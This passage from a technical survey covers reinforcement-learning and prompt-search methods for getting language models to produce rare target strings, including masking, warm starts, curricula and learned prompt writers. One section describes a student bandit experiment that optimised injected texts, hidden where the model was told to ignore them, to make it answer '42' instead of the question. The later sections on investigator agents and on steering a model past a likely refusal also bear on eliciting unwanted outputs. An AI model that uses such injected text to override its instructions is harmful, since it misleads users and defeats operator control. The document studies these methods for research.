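Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction*, trained a separate model to choose at most 1,000 words that each translation or image caption might need. On their largest dataset, with a vocabulary of 70,668 words, restricting the vocabulary this way cut the time for one pass through the data from 636 minutes to 231. BLEU scores were about the same as with the full vocabulary, so most of the benefit came from having far fewer scores to calculate. When the researchers shortened the initial supervised training, however, the restricted model learned more from rewards than the full one, though both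 scored very poorly.

A mask helps much more when the policy starts out nearly random. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2021) starts with an untrained network, which is given an image and an answer and rewarded for writing a question that leads another model to give that answer. The method, TrufLL, uses an ordinary language model to limit which words the network can choose next. The table shows how often the other model's top answer matched the given one.

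| Training method | 86-word vocabulary | 14,810-word vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 17% | 1% |
| Mask during training and testing | 48–56% | 34–35% |
| Mask during training only | 50% | 7% |

On the large vocabulary, the mask kept only words to which the language model gave a probability above 0.5% or 0.75%, depending on the version, so at most 200 words could pass at any step. If the untrained policy chose evenly among those words, each would be at least 74 times as likely to be picked as in an even choice among all 14,810.

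The last row of the table shows a drawback of masking. When Martin and colleagues removed the mask after training on the large vocabulary, only 8% of the policy's probability was on words that the mask would have allowed. The policy had learned to choose among the permitted words but not to avoid the others.

Ramamurthy and colleagues applied a mask to models that could already write. They suspected that vocabulary size was a core cause of unstable training, and designed a variant of PPO called NLPO to test this. NLPO keeps a slightly outdated copy of the policy and uses top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$, which allows only that copy's most likely tokens, as many as it takes to reach a total probability of 90%.

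On the film-review task, the average score for positive tone was 0.602 with PPO and 0.611 with NLPO. Making NLPO's mask stricter lowered its score to 0.588 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.579 at $p = 0.1$. If the number of actions had been the main obstacle, removing more of them should have helped. When both methods started from a model fine-tuned on the task, PPO scored slightly higher, with 0.626 against 0.620 for NLPO. NLPO still generally did better across all the tasks, which the researchers attribute mainly to the mask keeping the policy close to its recent behaviour.

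### How a mask can remove the target

A mask can prevent a model from ever sampling a target that it would otherwise sometimes produce. For example, the chat model described earlier starts a refusal 99.9% of the time and otherwise copies the target string. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would keep only the first word of the refusal, so the model would never produce a target that begins differently, no matter how many rollouts were run.

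Ramamurthy and colleagues describe the same danger on tasks that the starting model does badly. If the mask contains no knowledge of the task, they write, "it will be eliminating the wrong actions". Even a mask built for the task can leave out words that are needed. In most of Hashimoto and Tsuruoka's datasets, the 1,000 predicted words included about 95% of the words in the reference. If the misses were independent, all the words of a 16-word sentence would be available only 44% of the time. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka avoided this during training by including every reference word in the list.

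For a model that can already write, the possible gain from masking unlikely tokens is much smaller than the risk. A top-p mask at 0.9 keeps at least 90% of the probability, so rescaling raises a surviving token's probability by at most 11%, which compounds to a factor of at most 5.4 over 16 tokens. At best, a one-in-a-million string would become a one-in-185,000 string. If the mask removed any of the string's tokens, the model could not produce it at all.

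Before training, a short program can use the output of teacher forcing to check whether the mask would block any target token. A researcher who knows the string could also design a mask that always allows it. In the extreme case, the mask allows only the correct token at each step, and the model writes the string without any training. This would not show what the model does without the mask.

### Starting probability matters more than the number of options

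More options made learning much harder for Martin and colleagues' untrained network, while removing options did little for models that could already write. The results differ because the number of options does not affect the target's starting probability in the same way in both cases.

Consider a single choice in which only the target earns a reward. In the idealised escape-time formula, the other options affect the target's rate of growth only through the factor

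$$c = 1 + \sum_j q_j^2$$

where $q_j$ is option $j$'s share of the probability that doesn't belong to the target. If one alternative has nearly all of that probability, $c$ is close to 2. If many alternatives share it equally, $c$ is close to 1. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach a probability of one half, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1.

| Number of options | Starting probability of the target | How the others share the rest | Steps to reach 50% |
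|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Equally | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Equally | 1,010 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | Equally | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% | Only one other option | 510 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | One option has nearly all of it | 510 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | Equally | 1,010 |

In the first three rows, all options start equally likely, so adding options makes the target rarer and learning slower. In the last three rows, the target starts with a probability of 0.1% regardless of the number of options, and going from 2 options to 100,000 changes the learning time by at most a factor of two. The average wait for a first success is 1,000 samples in all three of these rows.

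Similarly, in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem, the vocabulary size determines the number of reward checks only if the model starts by guessing uniformly.

The film-quote experiment fits this explanation too. Clay and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B learned the quote if fine-tuning had already made it common, but not from a starting rate of zero, even though the vocabulary was the same in both runs.

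Other actions matter more when they are also rewarded. In Choshen and colleagues' simulation, ten common tokens each received half the target's reward, and the policy settled on them. An edit-distance reward can have the same effect, because many wrong strings receive partial credit. The formula also leaves out the weights that tokens share in a real network. None of the translation or masking experiments changed the number of actions while holding the target's starting probability fixed, so the claim that the number itself hardly matters is still supported mainly by the mathematics.

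### Large vocabularies in recent training

Training methods from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to think that a large vocabulary prevents convergence. *Stale but Stable* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on samples from slightly outdated models. It placed no restrictions on sampling, so any token in the vocabulary could appear. The probabilities used for sampling and those used for training stayed close, with a KL divergence of about 0.001.

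Some recent methods do remove unlikely tokens, but for a different reason. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes them because training systems usually generate text with fast, approximate software and calculate updates with slower, more precise software, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. For a token with probability $p$, the bound on the error in its log probability is proportional to $1-p$, so it is largest for unlikely tokens. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

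The method masks every token whose probability is less than about 2.3 millionths of the most likely token's. When Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on mathematics problems, ordinary training collapsed early, while training with the mask remained stable. Combining the mask with a second correction beat the ordinary run's best score by 26.55%.

Even such a permissive mask could remove a very implausible string. If the most likely token has a probability of 50%, the cutoff is about 1.1 in a million, so a target token with a probability of one in a million would be removed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a much stricter threshold, such as 1%, might also remove valid tokens in ordinary reasoning.

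A mask can also destabilise training if it applies to sampling but not to the update. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, studied models that sampled from at most 20 tokens at each step but calculated the update over the whole vocabulary. In this setup, subtracting a baseline no longer leaves the average update unchanged. They prove that adding a positive constant to every advantage then concentrates the policy further, while a negative constant spreads it out.

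Such a constant can arise in GRPO even though advantages add up to zero within a group, because many implementations give every token equal weight, so long outputs count for more than short ones. In the mathematics experiments, long answers failed more often, and counting unfinished answers as failures increased entropy. In longer runs, entropy rose out of control under truncated sampling but not under full sampling. With truncated sampling on a 9-billion-parameter model, calculating the update over only the tokens that the sampler could have chosen improved accuracy by 8.8 percentage points after ten steps. This made no difference with full sampling.

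A target-string run could easily have this problem. Suppose one rollout in a group of 64 writes the 16-token quote and stops, while the other 63 write 100 tokens each. The successful rollout has an advantage of 7.9 and each of the others has −0.13, but the failed rollouts contain almost 400 times as many tokens in total. The average advantage per token is therefore about −0.11, which should raise the entropy if the sampler is truncated. This is a prediction from Wang and colleagues' theorem, since they tested mathematics problems rather than fixed strings.

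One solution is to record which tokens the sampler allowed and apply the same mask in the update. *Sampler Replay* (2026) describes DeepSeek's "Keep Sampling Mask" this way. This removes the mismatch, but a token outside the mask still can't appear in a rollout, and the update doesn't raise its score directly. For a rare target, sampling at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, as in *Stale but Stable*, is safer because it leaves every token of the string available.

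## Reaching a string the model never samples

A string with a starting probability of one in a trillion won't turn up in any training run of practical length, even if the sampler allows every token. A researcher can raise its probability before reinforcement learning begins, reward partial matches, start each rollout partway through the string, or draw the rollouts from a different distribution. Most of these methods require the text of the string, and if a researcher has that, plain fine-tuning is usually less work. The methods are more useful for tasks where nobody can write the answer down in full or where training the model to copy it would teach the wrong thing.

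### A short warm start

A warm start is a brief round of supervised fine-tuning that makes the string common enough to sample before reinforcement begins. Raising the string's probability from one in a million to 1% is enough to give a batch of 256 rollouts a 92% chance of at least one hit. In the idealised single-choice model, this takes about five to nine supervised steps with a learning rate of 1. For a fixed string and prompt, training on a few copies of the text has much the same effect as making a few passes over one copy.

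Mixing the string with other text in the fine-tuning data gives some control over its final probability. When the film quote made up 20% of the fine-tuning examples, Clay and colleagues' four models produced it in 8% to 43% of samples. Tsilivis and colleagues' parity models matched the proportions in their data more closely. Someone aiming for a probability of 1% could start with the string as 1% of the examples, then check the result with teacher forcing.

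The clearest evidence for warm starts comes from Qwen3-8B, which never learned the quote from a hit rate of zero but reached 100% after fine-tuning. Results from larger tasks also support warm starts. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models that search for information in many steps, finds that about half of the papers it covers use a warm start. Those papers report steadier early training and faster learning. One web-browsing agent, WebSailor, had a much higher final score with a warm start than with rewards alone. According to the survey, how long the warm start should last is still an open question.

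A warm start that stops too early may not help. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, fewer than 2% of rollouts solved the two-step programming problems after fine-tuning. GRPO then raised the average log-probability per token by 0.020 for correct programs and by 0.066 for incorrect ones. The share of problems solved within 64 attempts rose only from 21.2% to 21.4%. In a target-string run, it would help to track the log-probability of the model's most common wrong output as well as the target's, since both can rise together.

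*What Broke & Why* advises never switching to reinforcement if the demonstrations are already better than anything the model will reach by itself. This is always the case when the demonstration is the exact text of the target string.

### Rewarding the string one token at a time

Staged targets start by rewarding the model for the first token alone. Once the model produces that token reliably, the reward requires the first two tokens, then the first three, and so on up to the whole string.

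In the earlier example, each of five tokens has a 10% chance given the ones before it. Under an exact-match reward, the first success takes 100,000 rollouts on average. With staging, each new token takes 10 rollouts on average, or 29 for a 95% chance of seeing it, so the model samples all five in about 50 rollouts plus whatever training it needs between stages. A stage can end before its token is fully learned. If the model produces each of the first four tokens only 90% of the time, the fifth stage starts with a success rate of 6.6%, and its first success takes about 15 rollouts on average.

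A model has to see a token more than once to learn it. By the escape-time formula, raising one of ten equally likely options to 50% probability takes about 12 steps with exact gradients, so five such stages would take at least 60 steps. This is still far shorter than the wait for a single exact match.

If each of the string's $T$ tokens has probability $q$, the model needs $q^{-T}$ rollouts on average to sample the whole string. Staging replaces that wait with $T$ waits of about $1/q$ rollouts each. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for reasoning problems, although its method works backwards from the last step.

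Staging helps only if the rarity is spread over several tokens. Suppose eight tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.0001. The stage that introduces the rare token takes about 10,000 rollouts, nearly as many as sampling the whole string without staging. The chat model that begins with a refusal 99.9% of the time has the same problem, because almost all the difficulty is in the first word. Computing each token's probability with teacher forcing shows whether the rarity is spread out or concentrated.

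When nobody knows the answer in advance, easier versions of the task can serve as stages. Prakash and Buvanesh did this with their graph puzzle, which the model had never solved under any of the reward methods they tried. They filled half of the training set with smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, and left the algorithm unchanged. The model then learned to solve the original graphs, with ten branches of ten nodes.

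The choice of easier task mattered. Graphs with only two branches taught the model to check two branches and stop, while graphs with very short branches taught it to look up the answer without searching. Neither helped with the hard puzzle. A mixture of all the sizes did work, so researchers don't have to guess the right difficulty. An arbitrary string offers fewer useful easier tasks than a puzzle. Practice on other strings doesn't teach the model which token comes next in this one, so the obvious easier task is to produce the string's own opening.

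### Starting from part of the answer

A reverse curriculum teaches the string starting from its end. The trainer begins the model's reply with most of the target string and lets the model write only the last piece. As the model improves, the trainer shortens the supplied part until the model writes the whole string.

In the five-token example, the first stage supplies four tokens and trains the model to raise the probability of the fifth from 10% to nearly 100%. This raises the probability of the whole string from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, and each later stage raises it another tenfold. The arithmetic is the same as for staged targets, but the reward can remain an exact match on the complete text. The trainer must be able to place text inside the model's reply. An unlikely first token remains a problem, since the curriculum leaves it until last.

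*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to worked solutions, choosing starting points at line breaks or at even intervals. AdaBack, a method by Amani and colleagues, adjusts the amount of help separately for each problem. It reveals a random share of the solution and scores a group of attempts, then reveals more next time if the average reward is below a threshold and less if it is above. It occasionally reveals nothing, so that the model also practises on the prompt it will face after training.

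They tested AdaBack on a chain of 16 parity calculations. A random answer in the right format has a one-in-65,536 chance of being correct, while a random last step is right half the time. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 1,024 examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning then stayed at a reward of 0.1, which the model earned for correct formatting alone. AdaBack solved the task in under 700 iterations. The 2024 reverse curriculum, which does not adapt to the model's progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

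This is strong evidence that prefixes can make training work when ordinary sampling almost never earns the reward. It is weaker evidence for using them on a fixed string, because the reason fine-tuning failed in this experiment doesn't apply there. The model had to calculate answers for new inputs, and 1,024 examples were too few to learn the rule, whereas a single string involves no rule and no new inputs. Amani and colleagues also found that prefixes didn't help chat models, or models whose pretraining had already covered most of the problem types.

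Later methods differ mostly in how they withdraw the help. *AgentOmnia* (2026) lengthens the prefix again if the success rate falls well below its threshold. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), on agents that act in many steps, moves the starting point back only after the agent succeeds reliably from the current one. Prefix-RFT, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, shortens the prefix on a fixed schedule and supplies it to only one rollout in each group.

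### Whether the supplied text counts in the update

If $h$ is the supplied prefix and $z$ is the rest of the target, the log-probability of the string splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, h)$$

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) leaves the prefix tokens out of the update because the current model didn't generate them. Training then raises only the second term directly. If a run on the film quote always supplied "life is like a box of chocolates", it could reach a perfect score while the model still almost never began the quote unprompted. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) instead trains on the complete text with the original question as the prompt, which raises both terms. For the prefix tokens, this is close to supervised fine-tuning.

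A third design puts the help in the prompt while sampling and removes it for the update. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) shows the model part of a reference solution, collects its answers, and calculates the gradient as if the model had seen only the original question. To correct for the difference, it weights each answer by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint.

For a target string, the hint could simply be a direct request containing the text. If $h$ now stands for this hint, the average corrected update under an exact-match reward is

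$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,h)}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,h)}\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = p\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the string's probability without the hint. This is the ordinary policy gradient. The hint removes the wait for a hit and most of the noise, but the average push is as weak as before, although Adam could make up for much of that. Dropping the correction would remove the factor $p$ altogether and turn the update into supervised fine-tuning on the string.

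A hint also fails to help GRPO if every rollout in a group copies the string correctly, because all the advantages are then zero. Methods that adjust the hint therefore aim for an intermediate success rate, such as the 50% that Amani and colleagues give as an example.

### Rewarding the log-probability

A trainer can use the string's log-probability as the reward, which is informative even before the model samples the string. The log-probability is −13.8 for a one-in-a-million string and rises to −11.5 when the string becomes ten times as likely.

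The method needs something for the model to sample, however. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, this is the reasoning $z$ that comes before the reference answer, and the gradient has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\big]$$

The first term reinforces reasoning that makes the answer more likely. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the answer. If the model writes no reasoning, the first term disappears and only fine-tuning remains. Rewarding the log-probability of a target string that should come straight after the prompt therefore amounts to fine-tuning on that string.

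Both situations occurred in the experiments. On short mathematics answers, where reasoning helps, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 17.1% correct to 43.3% with the log-probability reward, against 42.7% with ordinary correctness rewards. After fine-tuning on the answers alone, it scored 14.4%. On long proofs, the log-probability reward shortened the reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, and the model ended with almost the same average log-probability per token as fine-tuning, −1.112 against −1.113. With the plain probability as the reward, the model stayed at about −1.29, where it had started.

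*RLPR* (2025) uses the average of the token probabilities rather than their product, which varied too much and was sensitive to small changes such as synonyms. The average avoids tiny numbers, but it can hide the token that makes a string rare. With eight tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.0001, the average is already 0.88, and raising the rare token to 0.99 would add only 0.11. That token accounts for nearly all of the string's log-probability of −9.3, so a log-probability reward would increase much more if the token became likely.

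Someone with only a checker can approximate the same objective by rejection sampling, which means sampling until a correct output appears and then fine-tuning on it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this comes close to maximising the logarithm of the success probability $p$. But each update takes about $1/p$ rollouts, and when there is a single target string, every search finds a string the researcher already had.

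### Bonuses for rare and novel outputs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found that GRPO mostly reinforced correct proofs that a theorem-proving model already considered likely. It almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct ones. Their remedy ranks the $G$ outputs in a group from most to least likely, starting at zero, and reduces the reward for likely successes:

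$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. A correct output receives a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely and almost 1 if it is the least likely.

In one pass over 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 7,707. Ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the bonus solved 8,065. That version also used a stronger KL penalty and two updates per batch. GRPO with those two changes but no bonus solved 8,008, so the bonus accounts for perhaps 57 theorems.

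The bonus would do even less for an exact string. If a group contains one hit, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change in the size of its reward, and the advantage is still $\sqrt{G-1}$. If it contains several hits, they all have the same text and the same probability, so the bonus can't rank them. The bonus could matter if the reward accepts the string anywhere in a longer output, because it would then favour hits whose surrounding text is unlikely.

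A bonus for exact success is more useful alongside partial credit. *Generative Reasoning Recommendation via LLMs* (2025) trains a recommender in which exactly correct outputs are rare at first. It adds an advantage calculated from partial credit to one calculated from the chance that a random selection from the group contains an exact answer. Partial credit provides a signal before the first exact answer appears, and continues to do so when the whole group is correct and the bonus falls to zero.

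These bonuses for success have no effect before the first hit, but novelty bonuses do, because they reward outputs that differ from earlier ones even when every output fails. They can help if a few common replies take up most of the probability. For example, lowering the probability of the chat model's refusal from 99.9% to 50% could make the target up to 500 times as likely. Otherwise, novelty does little to guide the search, because there are about $10^{75}$ possible sequences of 16 tokens, and a million rollouts without a repeat would rule out only a million of them.

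Prakash and Buvanesh tested a related method that rewards a model when at least one of several attempts succeeds, which should encourage variety. With a weak KL penalty, the model began repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty at the start kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's lower bound of about $1/p$ checks suggests that no bonus can fix this in general.

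### Steering the sampler

Probabilistic inference offers a way to collect rare outputs more often while keeping track of how rare they really are. Zhao and colleagues built their method, RePULSe, to find bad outputs and make them less likely. It first defines a distribution that favours outputs with low rewards:

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}$$

The factor $\pi_\theta$ keeps the search on text that the model might write, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low rewards. Sampling from $\sigma$ directly is impractical, so RePULSe trains a second language model, $q$, to imitate it. RePULSe draws outputs from $q$, weights each by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}/q(y \mid x)$, and rescales the weights to sum to one. This is a form of importance sampling, with some bias when there are few samples. Each training step combines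 an ordinary reinforcement update with one that lowers the probability of the weighted outputs.

Besides the two-token demonstration, the researchers tested a 135-million-parameter model generating up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model generating up to 100. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. A separate reward model scored the outputs. In the first test, scores ran from about −7 to 7, and outputs below −5 counted as bad. In the second, scores ran from about −10 to 10, and outputs below −7 counted as bad. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so the researchers gave it half as many updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs than they did, over ten runs of the first test and five of the second. In the first test, the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare.

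Reversing the sign of the reward would turn the same method into a search for a rare target. If $q$ learned to write a one-in-a-million string half of the time, about 100 samples from $q$ would be enough to estimate the string's probability under the original model to within roughly 10%, whereas sampling directly from the original model would take about 100 million.

Getting $q$ to that point is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version of $\sigma$ that kept only outputs below a fixed score, and it did worse. They suspect that $q$ had nothing to learn from when no sample passed the threshold. An exact-match reward is a threshold of this kind, so $q$, like the original model, would learn nothing until it sampled the string, unless the reward also scored some failures higher than others. If the target string is known, $q$ is unnecessary, because the distribution of successes contains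 only that string and training on it is supervised fine-tuning. A learned sampler is worth training when many different outputs count as successes and nobody can list them.

### Choosing a method

The boundaries in the table are rough because they depend on the rollout budget. "Only its log-probability" means that someone else holds the text and returns only its log-probability, as might happen with a private test set. That is enough to train whatever the model writes before the string, including its reasoning, but fine-tuning on the string requires the text itself.

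| Starting probability | The string's text | Only its log-probability | Only a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Fine-tune, or use exact match to study reinforcement | Use exact match if a checker is available; track the log-probability | Exact match |
| 0.01% to 1% | Fine-tune, or use a short warm start and then exact match | Reward reasoning that raises the log-probability | More rollouts; extra weight for rare hits; partial credit if the score allows it |
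| Below 0.01%, with several unlikely tokens | Fine-tune, or use staged targets or a shrinking prefix | Reward reasoning that raises the log-probability | Partial credit, easier tasks or a learned sampler; with exact match alone, expect about $1/p$ rollouts |
| Below 0.01%, with one very unlikely token | Fine-tune; staging saves little | Reward reasoning that raises the log-probability; avoid averaging token probabilities | A novelty bonus if one common reply blocks the target; otherwise about $1/p$ rollouts |

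## Learning a prompt instead of changing the model

When the model is frozen and the policy $q_\phi$ chooses the prompt $x$, the chance of success is an average over prompts:

$$p = \sum_x q_\phi(x)\,\pi(y^* \mid x)$$

Suppose the frozen model $\pi$ produces the target string $y^*$ half the time when given one prompt from a list of 700, and never when given any of the other 699. A policy that picks prompts from the list at random starts with a success rate of one in 1,400. Training the policy can raise the rate to 50% but no further, because no prompt on the list does better.

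### Choosing from a fixed list

A bandit handles a fixed list by keeping the average reward of each prompt it has tried. A common rule, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the prompt $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the prompt's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the bandit has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of trials. The second term is large for prompts with few trials, so the bandit keeps going back to them before it settles on a favourite.

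Students on a Harvard course on AI safety ran two bandit experiments in 2025, with opposite results. In one, the bandit chose among 700 texts telling a small OpenAI model to answer "42". The chosen text went in a part of the prompt that the model had instructions to ignore, next to a factual or mathematical question. The reward was 1 if the model answered "42" and 0 if it answered the question. The average reward rose on all three sets of questions, and the same text did best on two of them.

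The winning texts were long and sounded official. When the students tried them on a reasoning model, the texts worked less often at high reasoning effort than at low, so how well a learned prompt works may depend on the settings as well as the model. Every text on the list was some form of direct request, so the bandit could find the most effective wording of that request but couldn't discover a different approach.

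In the other experiment, the prompts told the model to answer as a particular person. The students began with school mathematics, but the model solved the problems with every persona, so the bandit could not learn from correctness which one to choose. They then tried specialised questions about music, tennis and physics, and told the model to use only what the persona would know. As Albert Einstein, the model could answer most of the questions in every subject. On the music questions, the bandit chose Mozart least often because the answers given as Mozart digressed into his life story.

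A third attempt used true-or-false questions, with either 25 famous people or a set of character descriptions to choose from. The reward didn't rise, and the best options ended up with similar averages. The students thought the options differed too little compared with the noise from drawing a new random question for each trial.

### How many trials it takes to tell two prompts apart

Suppose one prompt succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test at the 5% significance level, each prompt needs about

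$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

trials. That is 39,000 trials for 25 personas and 1.1 million for 700 texts, although a bandit can save many of them by dropping the worst options early. The gap between the success rates enters the formula squared, so a large gap shows up quickly. Roughly ten trials each are enough to separate 10% from 60%. This is probably why one experiment learned and the other didn't.

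With too few trials, some option will still score highest by luck. If 25 equally good prompts each succeed half the time and get 400 trials each, the top scorer will average about five percentage points above its true rate. On the questions about common misconceptions, the winning persona was Einstein for the two smaller models and the Buddha for the largest, which could easily be chance. However, the winning character descriptions also improved results on separate validation questions, so some differences were real even though the reward curve stayed flat.

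Trying every prompt on the same questions removes much of the noise. Suppose two prompts give the same result on 90% of questions, only the better one succeeds on 7.5%, and only the worse one succeeds on 2.5%. About 310 shared questions are then enough to detect the five-point gap, compared with 1,560 separate questions for each prompt.

For a fixed target string, teacher forcing eliminates the noise, and ranking the whole list would take 700 model calls. Repeated trials are necessary only when the frozen model returns text without probabilities.

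### Unstable rewards in RLPrompt

Differences between inputs also caused problems for *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early system that trains a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for frozen models. One task was to turn negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa. Some sentences need only a word or two changed, so almost any prompt scores well on them, while others score badly whatever the prompt.

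To fix this, they tried a batch of prompts on each input and normalised the rewards within the batch, as GRPO does with several replies to one prompt. Five runs with normalisation earned higher rewards and progressed more steadily than five without. Without it, training collapsed easily at the original settings, and the researchers had to shift the rewards from a range of 50 to 100 to a range of −50 to 50. All-positive rewards had caused similar trouble in Choshen and colleagues' translation simulation.

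A second problem arose in classification tasks, where a policy rewarded for the probability of the correct label can find prompts that push the frozen model towards one label for every input. The researchers instead rewarded the gap between the probabilities of the correct label and the most probable wrong label, and multiplied the reward by a larger number when the correct label was more probable. The gap gives partial credit, and the multiplier makes a correct answer worth much more, like the exact-match bonus for a target string.

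The five-token prompts reached an average accuracy of 75.8% on seven classification datasets, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people. But many of the learned prompts were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for rewriting reviews. When the researchers restricted the policy to fluent prompts, the score for preserving the content of the review fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Gibberish prompts often kept working on other models, so they didn't work only because of quirks in the model they came from.

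### Training a model to write prompts for any string

RLPrompt's policy learned one task at a time. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a language model, the investigator, to read any target string $y$ and write a prompt that makes a frozen model produce it. The objective, averaged over many targets, has three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\phi(\cdot \mid y)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(q_\phi) + \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\phi(\cdot \mid y)}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

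The first term is the target's log-probability. The second, the entropy $H$, rewards variety among the prompts. The third rewards prompts to which the frozen model assigns high probability, which discourages gibberish.

If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ have the same value $\beta$, the best investigator writes each prompt with a probability proportional to $\pi(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability, given $y$, that the frozen model wrote $x$ before it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a prompt that makes the target twice as likely gets $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much weight, so the investigator can end up using only one effective strategy.

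Training has three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers took prompts from a dataset, recorded the frozen model's greedy continuation of each one, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the continuation. Running the model forwards is easy, so they could generate as many of these training pairs as they needed. This stage taught the investigator to write prompts on the right subject, but those prompts rarely made the exact target likely.

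The next stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs instead of numerical rewards. The investigator writes several prompts for each target, and the prompt that makes the target more likely wins each comparison. With $x^w$ as the winner and $x^l$ as the loser, DPO maximises

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q_\phi(x^w \mid y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid y)} - \beta \log \frac{q_\phi(x^l \mid y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid y)}\right)$$

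where $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the investigator before the update and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the order of the two prompts matters. A prompt that raises the string's probability from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-12}$ wins as clearly as one that raises it from 1% to 50%.

The last stage repeats the preference training with a penalty on strategies that earlier rounds have found. The reward becomes

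$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar q(x \mid y)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the earlier investigators. Suppose they would write one prompt with probability $e^{-20}$ and another with probability $e^{-60}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value in this experiment, the unfamiliar prompt gets a head start of 20. It can win even if it makes the target almost 500 million times less likely than the familiar one does.

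### The collapse into asking for repetition

Li and colleagues tested the method on 4,096 strings. They used Llama 3.1 8B as both the frozen model and the starting point for the investigator. They trained the investigator on a million pairs of prompts and continuations from web text, then on 25,000 further targets. Scores closer to zero mean the prompts made the targets more likely.

| Investigator | Average score | Best score among several prompts | Entropy |
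|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Preference training | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second round, with penalty | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Third round | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Fourth round | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Preference training gave the best average score but cut the entropy by more than half. Some runs learned to write mostly direct requests, which contained the target string and asked the model to repeat it. For a passage about red pandas, the investigator's prompt contained most of the passage. In later rounds, the penalty pushed the investigator towards other strategies, such as listing facts about the animal or writing the opening of an article that the target could continue. The combined investigator had a lower average score than preference training alone, but its prompts were more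 varied, so it scored highest when it could try several and keep the best.

The model could get these scores and still almost never write the exact string. The scores are probably averages per token, because an entropy of 0.9 would be far too low for a whole paragraph of web text. If so, a 50-token string with a score of −0.922 would have a probability of about $10^{-20}$, and one with a score of −0.528 about $3 \times 10^{-12}$.

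The targets were also easier than arbitrary strings. The researchers made them by giving the frozen model 64 tokens of web text and recording its greedy continuation, so each target had at least one prompt that produced it. The test measures how well an investigator can find prompts for text the model already writes. It does not show whether a prompt exists for a string that the model has never been seen to produce.

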